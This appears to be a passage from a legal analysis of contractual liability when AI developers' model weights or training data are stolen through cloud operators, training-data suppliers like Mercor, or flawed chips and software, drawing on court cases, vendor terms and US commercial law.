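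Under Tennessee law, which governed the contract, the charges were consequential damages if they were a natural but not a necessary result of weak security. Judge Cook concluded that they were not necessary, because a shop with poor security might never be attacked and the card companies could choose whether to impose charges after an attack. Visa had separately fined Spec's $10,000 for failing to meet the standard, but that fine did not depend on the attack. The court accepted that the larger charges were foreseeable but still classed them as consequential.

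That test could be very harsh on a developer. Weak security at a data centre does not necessarily lead to a theft, so a supplier could argue that every cost of a theft is consequential, including the investigators' fees. A developer can protect itself by listing in the contract the losses that both companies agree to treat as direct, as OpenAI did in its agreement with CoreWeave. The list would need to cover the costs that arise if weights are stolen.

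First Data also argued that the charges fell under a clause requiring Spec's to pay "third-party fees and charges". The court held that the phrase meant routine payment-processing costs. It followed the Eighth Circuit's *Schnuck Markets, Inc. v. First Data Merchant Services Corp* (2017), a dispute under Missouri law between First Data and a grocery chain that had also suffered a data breach. There too, the charges fell outside an exception for third-party fees, so the limit on the grocer's liability applied. General words about fees may not cover unusual costs, so a developer that wants to recover such costs is safer naming them in the contract.

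First Data made its position worse by withholding the money from card payments that it owed to Spec's. It had withheld about $2.2 million by the time Spec's sued, and eventually withheld $6.2 million. The court ruled that the withholding was the first material breach of the contract. Spec's own failure was not material, since card security was peripheral to the payment First Data expected for its services, the companies had kept working together, and Spec's had taken steps to fix the problem. First Data had to repay the money with interest.

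A developer that stopped paying its cloud bill after a theft could make the same mistake, particularly under agreements like CoreWeave's that forbid withholding payment. The ruling could also weaken a developer's right to terminate, because a supplier might argue that security is peripheral to a contract for computing. A developer has good grounds to disagree when the machines hold its most valuable asset, but it would be safer to state in the contract that a breach of the security clauses is material. Like *Silverpop*, the decision is unpublished, so it may persuade other courts but doesn't bind them.

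### Gross negligence and wilful misconduct

Many contracts remove the cap, and sometimes the exclusions, if the supplier was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. Wilful misconduct is deliberate wrongdoing, and gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, though states define it differently. A buyer can accept a cap for ordinary errors but has good reason to refuse one that also protects a supplier who knew about a serious danger and ignored it. Courts in some states, including New York, may refuse to let a contract shield a party from liability for its own gross negligence, even if the contract has no such exception.

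Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, shows how much money can depend on this argument. The case concerns an outage in which no data was stolen. In July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days and puts its loss at more than $500 million. Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability should be below $10 million, which is less than 2 per cent of the loss Delta claims.

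CrowdStrike relies on a June 2022 contract that, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, limits each company's liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages. To recover more than the contract allows, Delta needs a claim that those terms don't bar. It has alleged gross negligence, fraud, computer trespass and unfair business practices.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed some of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike but let the gross negligence claim proceed. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly called the company's handling of the update "horribly wrong", according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

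This was a limited victory for Delta, because at that stage the judge had to treat its allegations as true and ask only whether they could amount to gross negligence. LMT's negligence claim, also under Georgia law, failed later, when LMT had to produce evidence. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, CrowdStrike stressed that the judge had acknowledged its liability cap. It added that the gross negligence claim had survived because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely recognise between businesses that negotiate at arm's length.

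The case was still undecided in mid-2026. CrowdStrike said in its financial report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 that the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and AJC reported in June that Delta's suit and CrowdStrike's suit against Delta were both pending. No trial, settlement or final ruling has been publicly reported since. CrowdStrike may also argue that Delta could have avoided some of its loss, because United Airlines, which the same update hit, cancelled only about 1,500 flights.

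A developer could make a similar claim if its cloud operator had ignored repeated alarms about an intruder, or had given thousands of employees access to stored checkpoints. The developer would need the operator's internal records to show what managers knew and when. An ordinary configuration error would probably not be enough, even if it caused billions in losses, because gross negligence depends on how carelessly the supplier behaved.

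### Super-caps and security indemnities

A super-cap lets a developer recover more than the general cap by proving an ordinary breach, without showing extreme carelessness. The general cap is often based on the price of the service, which has little to do with the harm a leak could cause. Buyers can also argue that the supplier should bear more of the risk because it controls the safeguards.

A supplier's failure can also lead other people to sue the buyer. After the 2024 outage, passengers sued Delta as well as CrowdStrike. A security indemnity can pass the cost of such claims to the supplier, but the *Spec's* ruling suggests that the indemnity may be worth little if the exclusion of consequential loss also applies to it. The developer should ensure the contract states that the exclusion does not apply to the indemnity, and check whether the cap applies to it.

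Suppliers rarely offer this protection unless asked. In its financial report, CrowdStrike says its usual indemnity covers claims that its products infringe intellectual property. Customers of one of its services also get a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach, and CrowdStrike has bought insurance against claims under that warranty. A supplier may be more willing to accept a liability that it can limit and insure.

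Unlimited liability is much harder for a supplier to accept. The possible loss depends largely on what the customer chooses to store, and the operator may not know what that is worth. A single fault can also affect many customers at once, as it did at Silverpop. If an operator hosted ten developers and gave each a super-cap of $2 billion, one fault could cost it $20 billion. The operator would have to raise its prices to cover that risk, so the developers would pay for their own protection.

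SCL's *Liability for Data Security Breaches*, an article for technology lawyers, gives an example that favours the supplier. A cap limits the supplier's loss from a data breach to £675,000, and the customer is still about £1 million better off than if it had never outsourced the work. The author offers the example to prompt thought rather than to defend any particular cap.

The same reasoning applies to the invented contract, where a cap of $1 billion leaves $4 billion of the loss uncovered. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft, the uncovered risk costs the developer an average of $80 million a year. If renting saves the developer more than that compared with running its own machines, the contract could be a good deal despite the low cap. But the average matters less to a company that could not survive a $4 billion loss.

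### What the invented developer would recover

Suppose $30 million of the $5 billion loss is the cost of responding to the theft, such as investigating it and replacing compromised systems, and the other $4.97 billion is lost business. Suppose also that a court treats the response costs as direct loss and the lost business as consequential loss. If the developer proves everything, it recovers the smaller of the cap and the loss that the contract allows it to claim.

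| Contract terms | Loss that counts | Cap | Recovery | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential loss excluded | $30 million | $1 billion | $30 million | 0.6% |
| Consequential loss excluded, with a super-cap | $30 million | $2 billion | $30 million | 0.6% |
| Consequential loss allowed | $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 20% |
| Consequential loss allowed, with a super-cap | $5 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 40% |

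Removing the exclusion increases the developer's recovery by $970 million even at the lower cap, while doubling the cap adds nothing if the exclusion remains. A developer with limited bargaining power should therefore try to remove the exclusion before seeking a higher cap. If a court followed the strict test in *Spec's* and classed the response costs as consequential too, the recovery in the first two rows would fall to zero.

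The claim is also worth less than the amounts in the table, because the developer might lose. If the developer had a 70 per cent chance of proving each of breach, causation and amount, and the three were independent, it would have about a 34 per cent chance of proving all three. A claim capped at $1 billion would then be worth about $343 million before legal costs, which is a rough guide to what the developer might accept in a settlement.

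Even the super-cap may be too low to change the operator's behaviour. With a $2 billion cap, the invented contract's $30 million safeguard would save the operator only $20 million a year in expected payments. The cap would have to reach $3 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself, even if the developer won its case after every theft. If the developer could prove its case only half the time, the safeguard would save the operator just $25 million a year even with unlimited liability, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

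## What happened when a training-data supplier was breached?

Attackers breached Mercor, a training-data company, in March 2026. Meta stopped working with Mercor within days of the breach becoming public, while OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. The people who sued were Mercor's workers, whose personal data the breach had put at risk. For customers, leaving Mercor was a faster option than suing. LMT, which sued Silverpop over a stolen email list, waited more than five years for the final ruling and recovered nothing.

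### What Mercor did for its customers

Mercor began in 2023 by matching freelance programmers in India with American companies, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). It later began hiring doctors, lawyers and other professionals to help train AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) adds Google. The contracts and most details of what each developer bought are private.

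Mercor's workers often didn't know whose model they were training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. This secrecy limits what any one worker can leak, but it offers little protection once an intruder reaches Mercor's own records, which presumably show which developer each project belongs to.

### The attack, and what is known about it

Mercor linked the breach to LiteLLM, a free, open-source library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The hacking group TeamPCP had planted code in it that collected login credentials. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that the malicious versions were online for only about 40 minutes. But programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and a stolen credential keeps working until its owner replaces it.

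Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM, that it had moved promptly to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were examining it. It did not respond to her questions about Lapsus$, an extortion group that claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of workers talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how the group obtained the data.

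ComplianceHub's blog article *Five lawsuits Mercor data breach litigation breakdown* lists the allegedly stolen data as a 211-gigabyte user database, 939 gigabytes of source code, and roughly three terabytes of stored files that included video interviews and passports. If those figures are right, the stored files made up nearly three-quarters of the data by volume. But volume is a poor measure of the developers' loss, because video files are large and a few pages of grading instructions could be worth more to a rival than all of them.

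Mercor later described the effect on customer and contractor data as "very limited", citing an internal investigation, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Mercor had a reason to play down the incident because it was seeking new investment, and Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate it. Reports that the breach had exposed developers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote, and no developer has since publicly confirmed such a loss.

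### Meta stops work

Meta had suspended its work with Mercor by 4 April, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). WIRED, which broke the story, described the pause as indefinite. Later that month, a Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal and said Meta was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

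OpenAI investigated without stopping its projects, according to TechRepublic. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating, and ComplianceHub noted that Anthropic had made no public comment. In July, Outlook Business reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers and that Meta's suspension was indefinite.

It is unclear whether Meta has since returned. When Mercor announced new funding in November 2026, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, posted that the company had spent two years building training data "for every frontier lab", according to NDTV. That could include Meta as either a past or a current customer. His longer announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), mentions neither Meta nor the breach.

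### Why a pause comes first

A developer can pause work long before it could prove a claim for damages. Meta paused work while the investigations were still running. A pause keeps new instructions and data away from a supplier that may still have an intruder in its systems. It also gives the supplier a reason to cooperate, because answering the developer's questions may be the only way to get the work back.

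Pausing work with a training-data supplier can also be fairly cheap. A developer that orders work project by project can stop ordering and owe only for work already done. Meta had alternative suppliers, including Scale AI, in which it had bought a 49 per cent stake in June 2025. Pausing a cloud contract would usually cost more, because the developer may still have to pay for idle machines.

A developer's contract determines whether it may stop work. If it has promised to buy a minimum amount, it needs a right to suspend, or the pause may itself be a breach. First Data made that kind of mistake when it withheld money from Spec's. It is not publicly known whether Meta used a suspension clause or just stopped ordering.

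A pause does not remove material that the supplier already holds. Meta can revoke CoreWeave's access to its data under their agreement, but a training-data firm may have copies of old instructions in its chat messages, support tickets and backups. A developer would therefore want a right to have that material returned or deleted, except for logs that investigators need.

Much of the cost of a pause also falls on contractors who had no part in the security failure. Outlook Business reports that contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what Mercor bills. If a hypothetical customer spending $10 million a month stopped work, and Mercor found its contractors nothing else to do, the contractors would lose $6 million to $7 million a month and Mercor would lose $3 million to $4 million. Workers whose data leaked could therefore also lose most of the income at stake.

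Outsiders can't tell how much Meta's pause cost Mercor. Foody said in July that annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months, a period that included the breach. By November he put it at $3 billion, based on $250 million of gross sales in the latest month. If Meta had been spending $100 million a year, growth that large would have hidden the loss of its spending.

The breach doesn't seem to have deterred investors. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the November funding round valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Mercor might have grown even faster without the breach, so its success does not prove that the pause did Mercor no harm. But the case gives other suppliers little evidence that a serious breach ruins a fast-growing company.

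### What customers did after two other exposures

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages of project material for customers including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The exposure involved no hacking. Some documents were marked confidential, and others listed workers' email addresses and pay details. Scale said it was investigating and turned off public sharing.

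Customers were leaving Scale at about that time, but probably for another reason. Reuters had reported more than a week earlier that Google planned to cut ties because Meta, a direct rival, was buying a large stake in Scale. The exposed documents may have given customers another reason to leave, but nobody outside those companies can separate the two motives. A supplier could use the same uncertainty in court to dispute how much business it lost because of a breach, or how much the breach harmed a customer.

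OpenAI's response to a breach at Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier, was clearer. In November 2025 an attacker copied a Mixpanel dataset that included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some users of OpenAI's API. OpenAI said the breach had not exposed chats, passwords or payment details. It removed Mixpanel from its live services, stopped using the company and announced stricter security reviews of its other suppliers.

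OpenAI dropped Mixpanel after a breach that exposed fairly limited data, but kept working with Mercor after one that may have exposed training secrets. The severity of a breach evidently isn't the only thing that determines a customer's response. A supplier with a network of specialists and several years' experience working with AI developers is harder to replace than an analytics tool. Differences in what the investigations found may also explain the choice.

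### Two kinds of loss

The Mercor breach put developers' training methods and workers' personal data at risk, and different parties can sue over each. The table shows the main claims under US law.

| What leaked | Who can sue | Whom they can sue | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's training methods | The developer | Mercor | Breach of contract |
| A developer's training methods | The developer | The thief, or anyone who knowingly uses the stolen material | Trade-secret law |
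| A worker's personal data | The worker | Mercor, and possibly its own suppliers | The worker's contract, negligence and privacy statutes |
| Mercor's source code | Mercor | The thief, or anyone who knowingly uses the code | Trade-secret law |

One file can contain several parties' information. PYMNTS reports that the workers' lawsuits allege the breach exposed screenshots of their computers. A screenshot could show a worker's private messages beside a developer's grading instructions. Neither could sue over the other's information, although the developer might have to pay if the worker had a valid claim against it.

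Coverage of Mercor up to November 2026 mentions no lawsuit or refund claim by a customer. That is weak evidence that none made a claim, because a customer could have settled privately with Mercor for a discount or free work. A developer might avoid suing because it would have to describe the secrets it had lost, at least to the court and Mercor's lawyers, and would damage relations with a supplier it might still need.

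### What trade-secret law adds

The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer's grading instructions could qualify if they reveal how it trains its models and competitors could profit from them.

The Act lets the owner sue people with whom it has no contract. These include a hacker or anyone else who acquires the secret by improper means, and a company that uses the secret when it knows or has reason to know it was stolen. A liability cap in the developer's contract with Mercor would not normally protect either of them.

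A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and award the owner's actual loss, plus any gain to the defendant that the loss does not already cover. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. Suppose stolen instructions cost a developer $20 million in lost business and saved a rival $50 million in research, with no overlap. The developer could recover $70 million, or up to $210 million if the theft was wilful and malicious. A contract claim would usually cover only the developer's own $20 million, subject to any cap and exclusions.

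Trade-secret law is much less useful against a supplier that was merely careless. A supplier that loses a customer's secrets to a hacker usually has not acquired them improperly or chosen to disclose them, so the customer would have to rely mainly on its contract. Trade-secret law would be more useful if the supplier knowingly passed one customer's secrets to another. In their lawsuits, the workers accuse Mercor of training clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the suits.

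The developer's contract still matters in a trade-secret lawsuit against a thief, because confidentiality and security terms help to show that the developer took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Scale AI kept instructions in documents open to anyone with the link. A developer that knew of such a practice and tolerated it would have a weaker case and could lose.

Even a strong claim is little use if the thief is anonymous or beyond the reach of the courts. It is also hard to prove that a rival used a stolen training method, since the finished model may show no trace of it. A rival that developed the same method independently has done nothing wrong. If the thief publishes the material widely, it may no longer be secret. A developer therefore has good reason to seek a court order before the information spreads.

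### When rivals share a supplier

Mercor worked for several rival developers, so anyone who obtained its files could in principle compare how OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google judge answers. That comparison would be more informative than one company's instructions alone. A developer outside the group could gain the most, since it would learn from all of them without any of its own information being exposed.

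Customers could also find one another's secrets in the leaked files. An engineer who downloaded the files to check what his company had lost might open a competitor's instructions. If his company then used them, it would risk a trade-secret claim, so a careful developer would leave the search to outside investigators or lawyers who don't work on its models.

Some knowledge moves between a supplier's customers without any theft. Foody presents this as an advantage of working with both AI developers and other businesses: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Mercor may become better at designing tests in general without revealing any customer's secret, but general skill can be hard to separate from one customer's method. After a breach, a rival could claim that it learned a technique through ordinary dealings with the supplier rather than from stolen files.

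Mercor would also have to pay all its customers' claims from the same funds. At the time of the breach, it was billing about $1 billion a year and keeping roughly $300 million to $400 million of that after paying contractors, before its other costs. If four developers each proved a loss of $500 million, their claims would total $2 billion, or at least five years of the income left after paying contractors. Without large insurance cover or new investment, Mercor could not have paid them all in full, even if no contract capped its liability.

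A developer that is alone in pausing work with a supplier may also help its competitors. Meta's pause put pressure on Mercor to investigate and improve its security, and the customers that stayed would benefit from any improvements without interrupting their own projects. Each developer may therefore prefer to wait for another to pause. Developers could avoid this by each writing the same suspension right into their contracts, although competitors would need legal advice before agreeing to boycott a supplier together.

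### The workers' lawsuits

People began suing Mercor within days of the disclosure. On 1 April, Lisa Gill of Hawaii sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California. She alleged that it lacked basic security protections and that the attack had exposed the data of more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. HR Dive counted at least four such cases in the same court that month, and by 23 April the Wall Street Journal had counted at least seven class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected.

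The workers may have to take their claims to private arbitration instead of court. ClaimsHero's *Mercor data breach claim*, a law firm's advertisement for clients, says that Mercor's agreement with its workers requires disputes to go to arbitration. In January 2025, a judge in the same federal court enforced an arbitration agreement in a case about a leak of 75,000 Tesla workers' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Breach Litigation Over Staff Data Leak Sent to Arbitration* (2025). The Tesla contract adopted the rules of JAMS, the arbitration body that ClaimsHero says Mercor's agreement names.

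Arbitration could be expensive for Mercor. ClaimsHero plans to bring large numbers of individual claims, and a company facing such claims often has to pay most of the fees for each one. Hypothetically, if 5,000 workers filed claims and each cost Mercor $2,000 in initial fees, it would owe $10 million before anyone had decided whether it was at fault. Arbitration bodies have rules for grouping similar cases that could lower the bill.

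Workers also have to show that Mercor's conduct caused their harm. In May 2026 a federal court in Michigan dismissed claims by former employees of a staffing company that had suffered a ransomware attack. They had standing because they alleged that the attackers published their data on the dark web, but their negligence claim failed for lack of causation, according to Inside Class Actions' *Standing found but negligence fails* (2026). The court left them free to file a revised complaint.

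California's privacy law lets residents claim an amount set by statute, currently about $100 to $800 per person per incident, without proving what they lost. They can do so if certain kinds of unencrypted data leak because a company lacked reasonable security. If 5,000 of Mercor's affected workers lived in California and won, they would receive between $500,000 and $4 million in total. A developer suing over its training methods has no equivalent right to a preset amount.

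Workers could sue a developer too, even though they signed up with Mercor. After hackers exploited the file-transfer tool MOVEit in 2023, for example, people whose data leaked sued the tool's maker, companies that used it, and businesses that had hired those companies. The defendants in *In re MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* included Pension Benefit Information, a data company, and Genworth, an insurer that had used its services. One ruling in that case, Burroughs (2025), dismissed the invasion-of-privacy claims but let much of the litigation continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *MOVEit cyberattack case to proceed with some claims trimmed*.

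The comparison with Mercor is imperfect because insurers such as Genworth collected their customers' data and gave it to a supplier, while Mercor's workers gave their data directly to Mercor. Workers would have a better argument against a developer that had itself received their data. One of the lawsuits alleges that Mercor shared background checks with its partners in breach of federal rules, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

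At least one group of workers has also sued companies further down the supply chain. Their complaint accuses Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve, a compliance company, of negligently failing to protect the workers' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI talent recruiter Mercor hit with suit over March data breach*. It also relies on an Illinois law that requires employers to tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews and to get their consent. By mid-November 2026, no ruling or settlement had been publicly reported in any of the workers' cases, so it remains unclear whether the cases will stay in court and whether LiteLLM will be held liable for its part in the breach.

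## Who answers for insecure chips and software that a supplier bought from others?

Cloud operators build little of the equipment they rent out. A typical operator buys servers from a company such as Supermicro or Dell, which fits them with Nvidia's chips and firmware that another company may have written. The operator then adds software, much of it open source, meaning that anyone can use and change the code for free. Cen and colleagues observe that responsibility and liability become fragmented when many organisations jointly produce AI systems. If a thief takes model weights through a flaw in one of these parts, the developer usually has a contract with the operator but not with the company that introduced the flaw.

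### A flaw in the software for sharing chips

Many operators run programs in containers, packages that keep each program separate from the others on the same machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit lets these programs use Nvidia chips. If the separation fails on a machine that customers share, one customer may be able to reach another's data.

In July 2025 Nvidia disclosed a critical flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. Its severity score is 9.0 out of 10 in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. An attacker could use it to gain control beyond the container, read or alter data, and disable the service. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that it could seriously threaten managed AI services (The Hacker News, *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services*, 2025). Wiz estimated that it affected 37 per cent of cloud environments (TechRepublic,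 *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*).

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, assessed the flaw the next day and knew of no attacks using it, but that was too early to be very reassuring. A forecast in the GCVE record, dated October 2026, puts the chance of such attacks within 30 days at about 3 per cent.

The flaw was simple to fix. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists the corrected versions as 1.17.8 of the toolkit and 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, a related Nvidia program. Whoever ran the host machine had to install them, which on a managed service meant the cloud operator. A customer that rents bare metal and runs its own software, as OpenAI does with CoreWeave, would probably have had to install them itself. The flaw also affected other companies' products. A notice from the software company Red Hat, summarised in the GCVE record, puts the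 number of fixed products at 42.

Responsibility for a theft can change once a fix for the flaw is released. A promise of reasonable safeguards would probably not cover the flaw while it was unknown, but an operator that left the fix uninstalled for weeks could well have broken that promise. CoreWeave's guarantee to OpenAI extends to its subcontractors, but a company that only sells chips or licenses software to CoreWeave may not count as one. If the theft happened before the fix was released, the developer might therefore have no claim against its operator and would have to seek a remedy from Nvidia.

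### What Nvidia promises

The contracts between Nvidia and the large cloud operators are private. Nvidia sells on standard terms that it supplies when it acknowledges an order, unless the buyer has negotiated its own agreement. The biggest operators have probably negotiated their own, so Nvidia's published terms are only a guide to what they accept.

Nvidia's software licence, updated in May (Nvidia, 2026), covers its AI, networking and confidential-computing products, so the same general terms apply to tools meant to keep weights secret. Nvidia promises that a paid product will substantially match its documentation for 30 days after delivery. It also promises that, to its knowledge, the product contains no malicious code at delivery "which would render the Enterprise Product unusable". The second promise doesn't cover accidental flaws, and it might not cover even code planted to copy weights,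 because the product would still work.

If Nvidia confirms that it broke either promise, it will repair or replace the product, or end the licence and refund unused prepaid fees. The customer has no other remedy for that breach, and Nvidia provides everything else "as is". Nvidia's total liability cannot exceed what it received for the product in the previous 12 months, or $100 if the software was free. The licence also excludes liability for lost profits, lost data and consequential loss. These limits do not apply to a breach of confidentiality. But Nvidia does not normally receive the developer's weights, so a flaw in its software would rarely breach a duty to keep them confidential.

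Customers may not get even this much protection for the Container Toolkit. Nvidia publishes it under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that provides code as is and excludes liability for almost all losses, unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise. For such components, the open-source licence appears to take precedence over Nvidia's commercial licence. The Apache licence allows a company to sell its own warranty on the code, so a large customer could ask Nvidia for one.

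Similar disclaimers protect the developers of most open-source libraries, including LiteLLM, which Mercor linked to its breach. Developers have a good argument for these disclaimers, since a volunteer who earns nothing from a library could not pay for a billion-dollar theft and would probably stop publishing the code if a court might order payment. The company that chose the free library and earns money from it is better placed to check it.

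A developer may have a direct contract with Nvidia even if it rents all its machines. A licence from Nvidia (2024) went directly to customers who obtained its software through an approved cloud company. The licence for Nvidia's AI Enterprise software, in a copy hosted by Microsoft, is also between Nvidia and the user. A direct contract lets the developer sue Nvidia, but it would normally also bind the developer to Nvidia's disclaimers and liability caps.

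Nvidia promises little more for hardware. The *Terms of Sale* (2025) for its online shop expressly do not guarantee that products will be free from security vulnerabilities. They make the buyer responsible for problems caused by installing updates late, and cap Nvidia's liability at the price paid. They also forbid resale, and a cloud operator ordering thousands of chips would not use the shop.

Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) are closer to the terms of a data-centre purchase, since DGX is Nvidia's own line of AI systems. If a system has a defect in materials or workmanship, Nvidia will repair it, replace it or refund the price. The customer is responsible for the security of its software and data "at all times". Nvidia grades support requests by severity, which affects how quickly it responds but not what the customer pays. The top grade is for a fault that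 has halted the customer's business, so a theft of model weights that leaves the business running might not qualify.

### Server makers and firmware authors

Supermicro, which builds servers around other companies' chips, gives a limited warranty on its products and disclaims every other warranty. An older version of its *Limited Warranty* did not cover processors, chipsets or other third-party components, so a buyer with a faulty chip would have had to turn to the chip's maker. Under Supermicro's *Legal Disclaimer*, buyers use its server-management software at their "sole risk". GIGABYTE, another server maker, similarly accepts no liability for loss of or damage to data stored on its machines, according to its *Enterprise Products Warranty Information*.

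Delivery terms could affect who bears the loss if someone tampers with a server on its way to the data centre. Supermicro's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) pass ownership and the risk of damage to the buyer once goods delivered from Supermicro's premises are available to the carrier. Supermicro could argue that the buyer bears the loss from any later tampering. Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale* treat the buyer as having accepted the equipment when Dell gives it to the carrier, before the buyer can inspect it, although the buyer keeps its warranty rights.

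AMI, a firmware company, promises that its products will be free from defects in materials and workmanship and will perform substantially as the user's guide describes. But a guide may explain how to update the firmware without promising that it has no security flaws. The server maker also usually holds the firmware contract, so the operator and the developer may not be able to rely on AMI's promise.

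| Company | Who usually has a contract with it | What that customer can usually claim for a security flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | The developer | Damages if the operator broke its security promises, up to the cap |
| Server maker | The cloud operator | Repair, replacement or refund of defective hardware |
| Chip designer | The server maker or cloud operator, and sometimes the developer for software | Repair, replacement or refund, with a low cap on anything more |
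| Firmware author | The server maker | A remedy if the firmware does not match its guide |
| Open-source authors | Anyone who uses the code, through its licence | Usually nothing |

### What US sales law adds

When a company buys goods in the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code adds promises that the contract may not mention. Under the implied warranty of merchantability, goods from a merchant who regularly sells that kind of product must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller has reason to know that the buyer needs the goods for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's skill to choose them, the goods must be fit for that purpose too.

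An operator could argue that a server is not fit for a data centre if its firmware lets outsiders in. The maker would reply that all complex software has flaws, and that a flaw it can fix with an update does not make the server unfit. The operator would have a stronger case if it had told the maker that the server would hold secret model weights and the maker had recommended that server.

Sellers can disclaim both warranties. A disclaimer of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and, if it is in writing, must be conspicuous, which is why so many contracts print it in capital letters. The phrase "as is" normally disclaims both warranties too. The published Nvidia and Supermicro terms disclaim both implied warranties by name.

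The Code also lets a seller limit the buyer to repair or replacement. If that limited remedy fails of its essential purpose, the buyer can use the Code's ordinary remedies instead. The usual example is a seller who repeatedly tries and fails to repair a machine. After model weights are stolen, a repair may work perfectly, as Nvidia's update did, without undoing the theft. The buyer could argue that repair was never an adequate remedy for this kind of loss, but the seller could answer that the clause was meant only to provide a working product.

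Even a buyer who won that argument might not recover lost profits. Many courts treat an exclusion of consequential loss as separate from the limited remedy and enforce it unless it is unconscionable, which is hard to show in a deal between two companies. Under Nvidia's DGX terms, the limits on its liability also continue to apply if the limited remedy fails.

A buyer can also lose its claim by acting too late. It must notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovers the breach or should have discovered it. It normally has four years from delivery to sue, even if the defect was hidden. If a firmware flaw were first discovered in the fifth year after a server's delivery, the buyer would be too late to sue unless the seller had expressly promised how the server would perform in future.

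A developer that rents computing may get none of these rights, because the Code's sales rules apply to goods and cloud computing is mainly a service. When a contract includes both, courts usually ask which part predominates. Bare-metal rental is the hardest case to classify because the customer has a whole machine to itself. The Code's separate rules for leases of goods may not apply either, because a lease transfers possession and a rented machine stays in the operator's building, under the operator's physical control.

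If a court did treat bare-metal rental as a lease, the developer might gain a claim against the manufacturer. In a finance lease, where the lessor essentially pays for equipment that someone else supplies, the customer can rely on the warranties the supplier gave the lessor, subject to the same limits. But a cloud operator that chooses, installs and maintains its own servers does much more than finance them, so its rental probably wouldn't qualify as a finance lease.

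### Suing a company further up the chain

A developer that has no contract with a chip or server maker first has to overcome privity, the rule that generally only the parties to a contract can sue on it. The main exception is for third-party beneficiaries, those the parties intended to benefit. Using machines that the operator bought doesn't by itself make the developer a beneficiary. The operator could negotiate a clause that names the developer as one, and the developer could then sue the maker directly, subject to the liability caps in that contract. Nvidia's online sale terms exclude all third-party beneficiary rights.

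The Uniform Commercial Code relaxes privity, the requirement that anyone suing for breach of warranty have a contract with the seller, but mostly for people who suffer physical injury. Two of the three versions of the rule that it offers states protect only individuals. The third can also protect companies, but only a minority of states have adopted it, and sellers can still limit their liability for business losses.

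A company can sue another for negligence without having a contract with it, but the economic loss rule, which counted against LMT in *Silverpop*, can block those claims too.

In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers with defective turbines sued the turbine maker, which had sold the turbines to the shipbuilder, for repair costs and lost income. The US Supreme Court held that contract and warranty law should deal with this kind of loss because the defects had damaged only the turbines themselves. The court was applying maritime law, but many state courts follow the same approach. A developer that rents machines with flawed chips is in a similar position to those charterers.

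The rule does not normally protect a manufacturer whose product damages other property. A developer could argue that its weights are separate property, but the argument would be stronger if an attacker had deleted or corrupted the weights than if a thief had copied them, because copying leaves the originals intact. Courts may also disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

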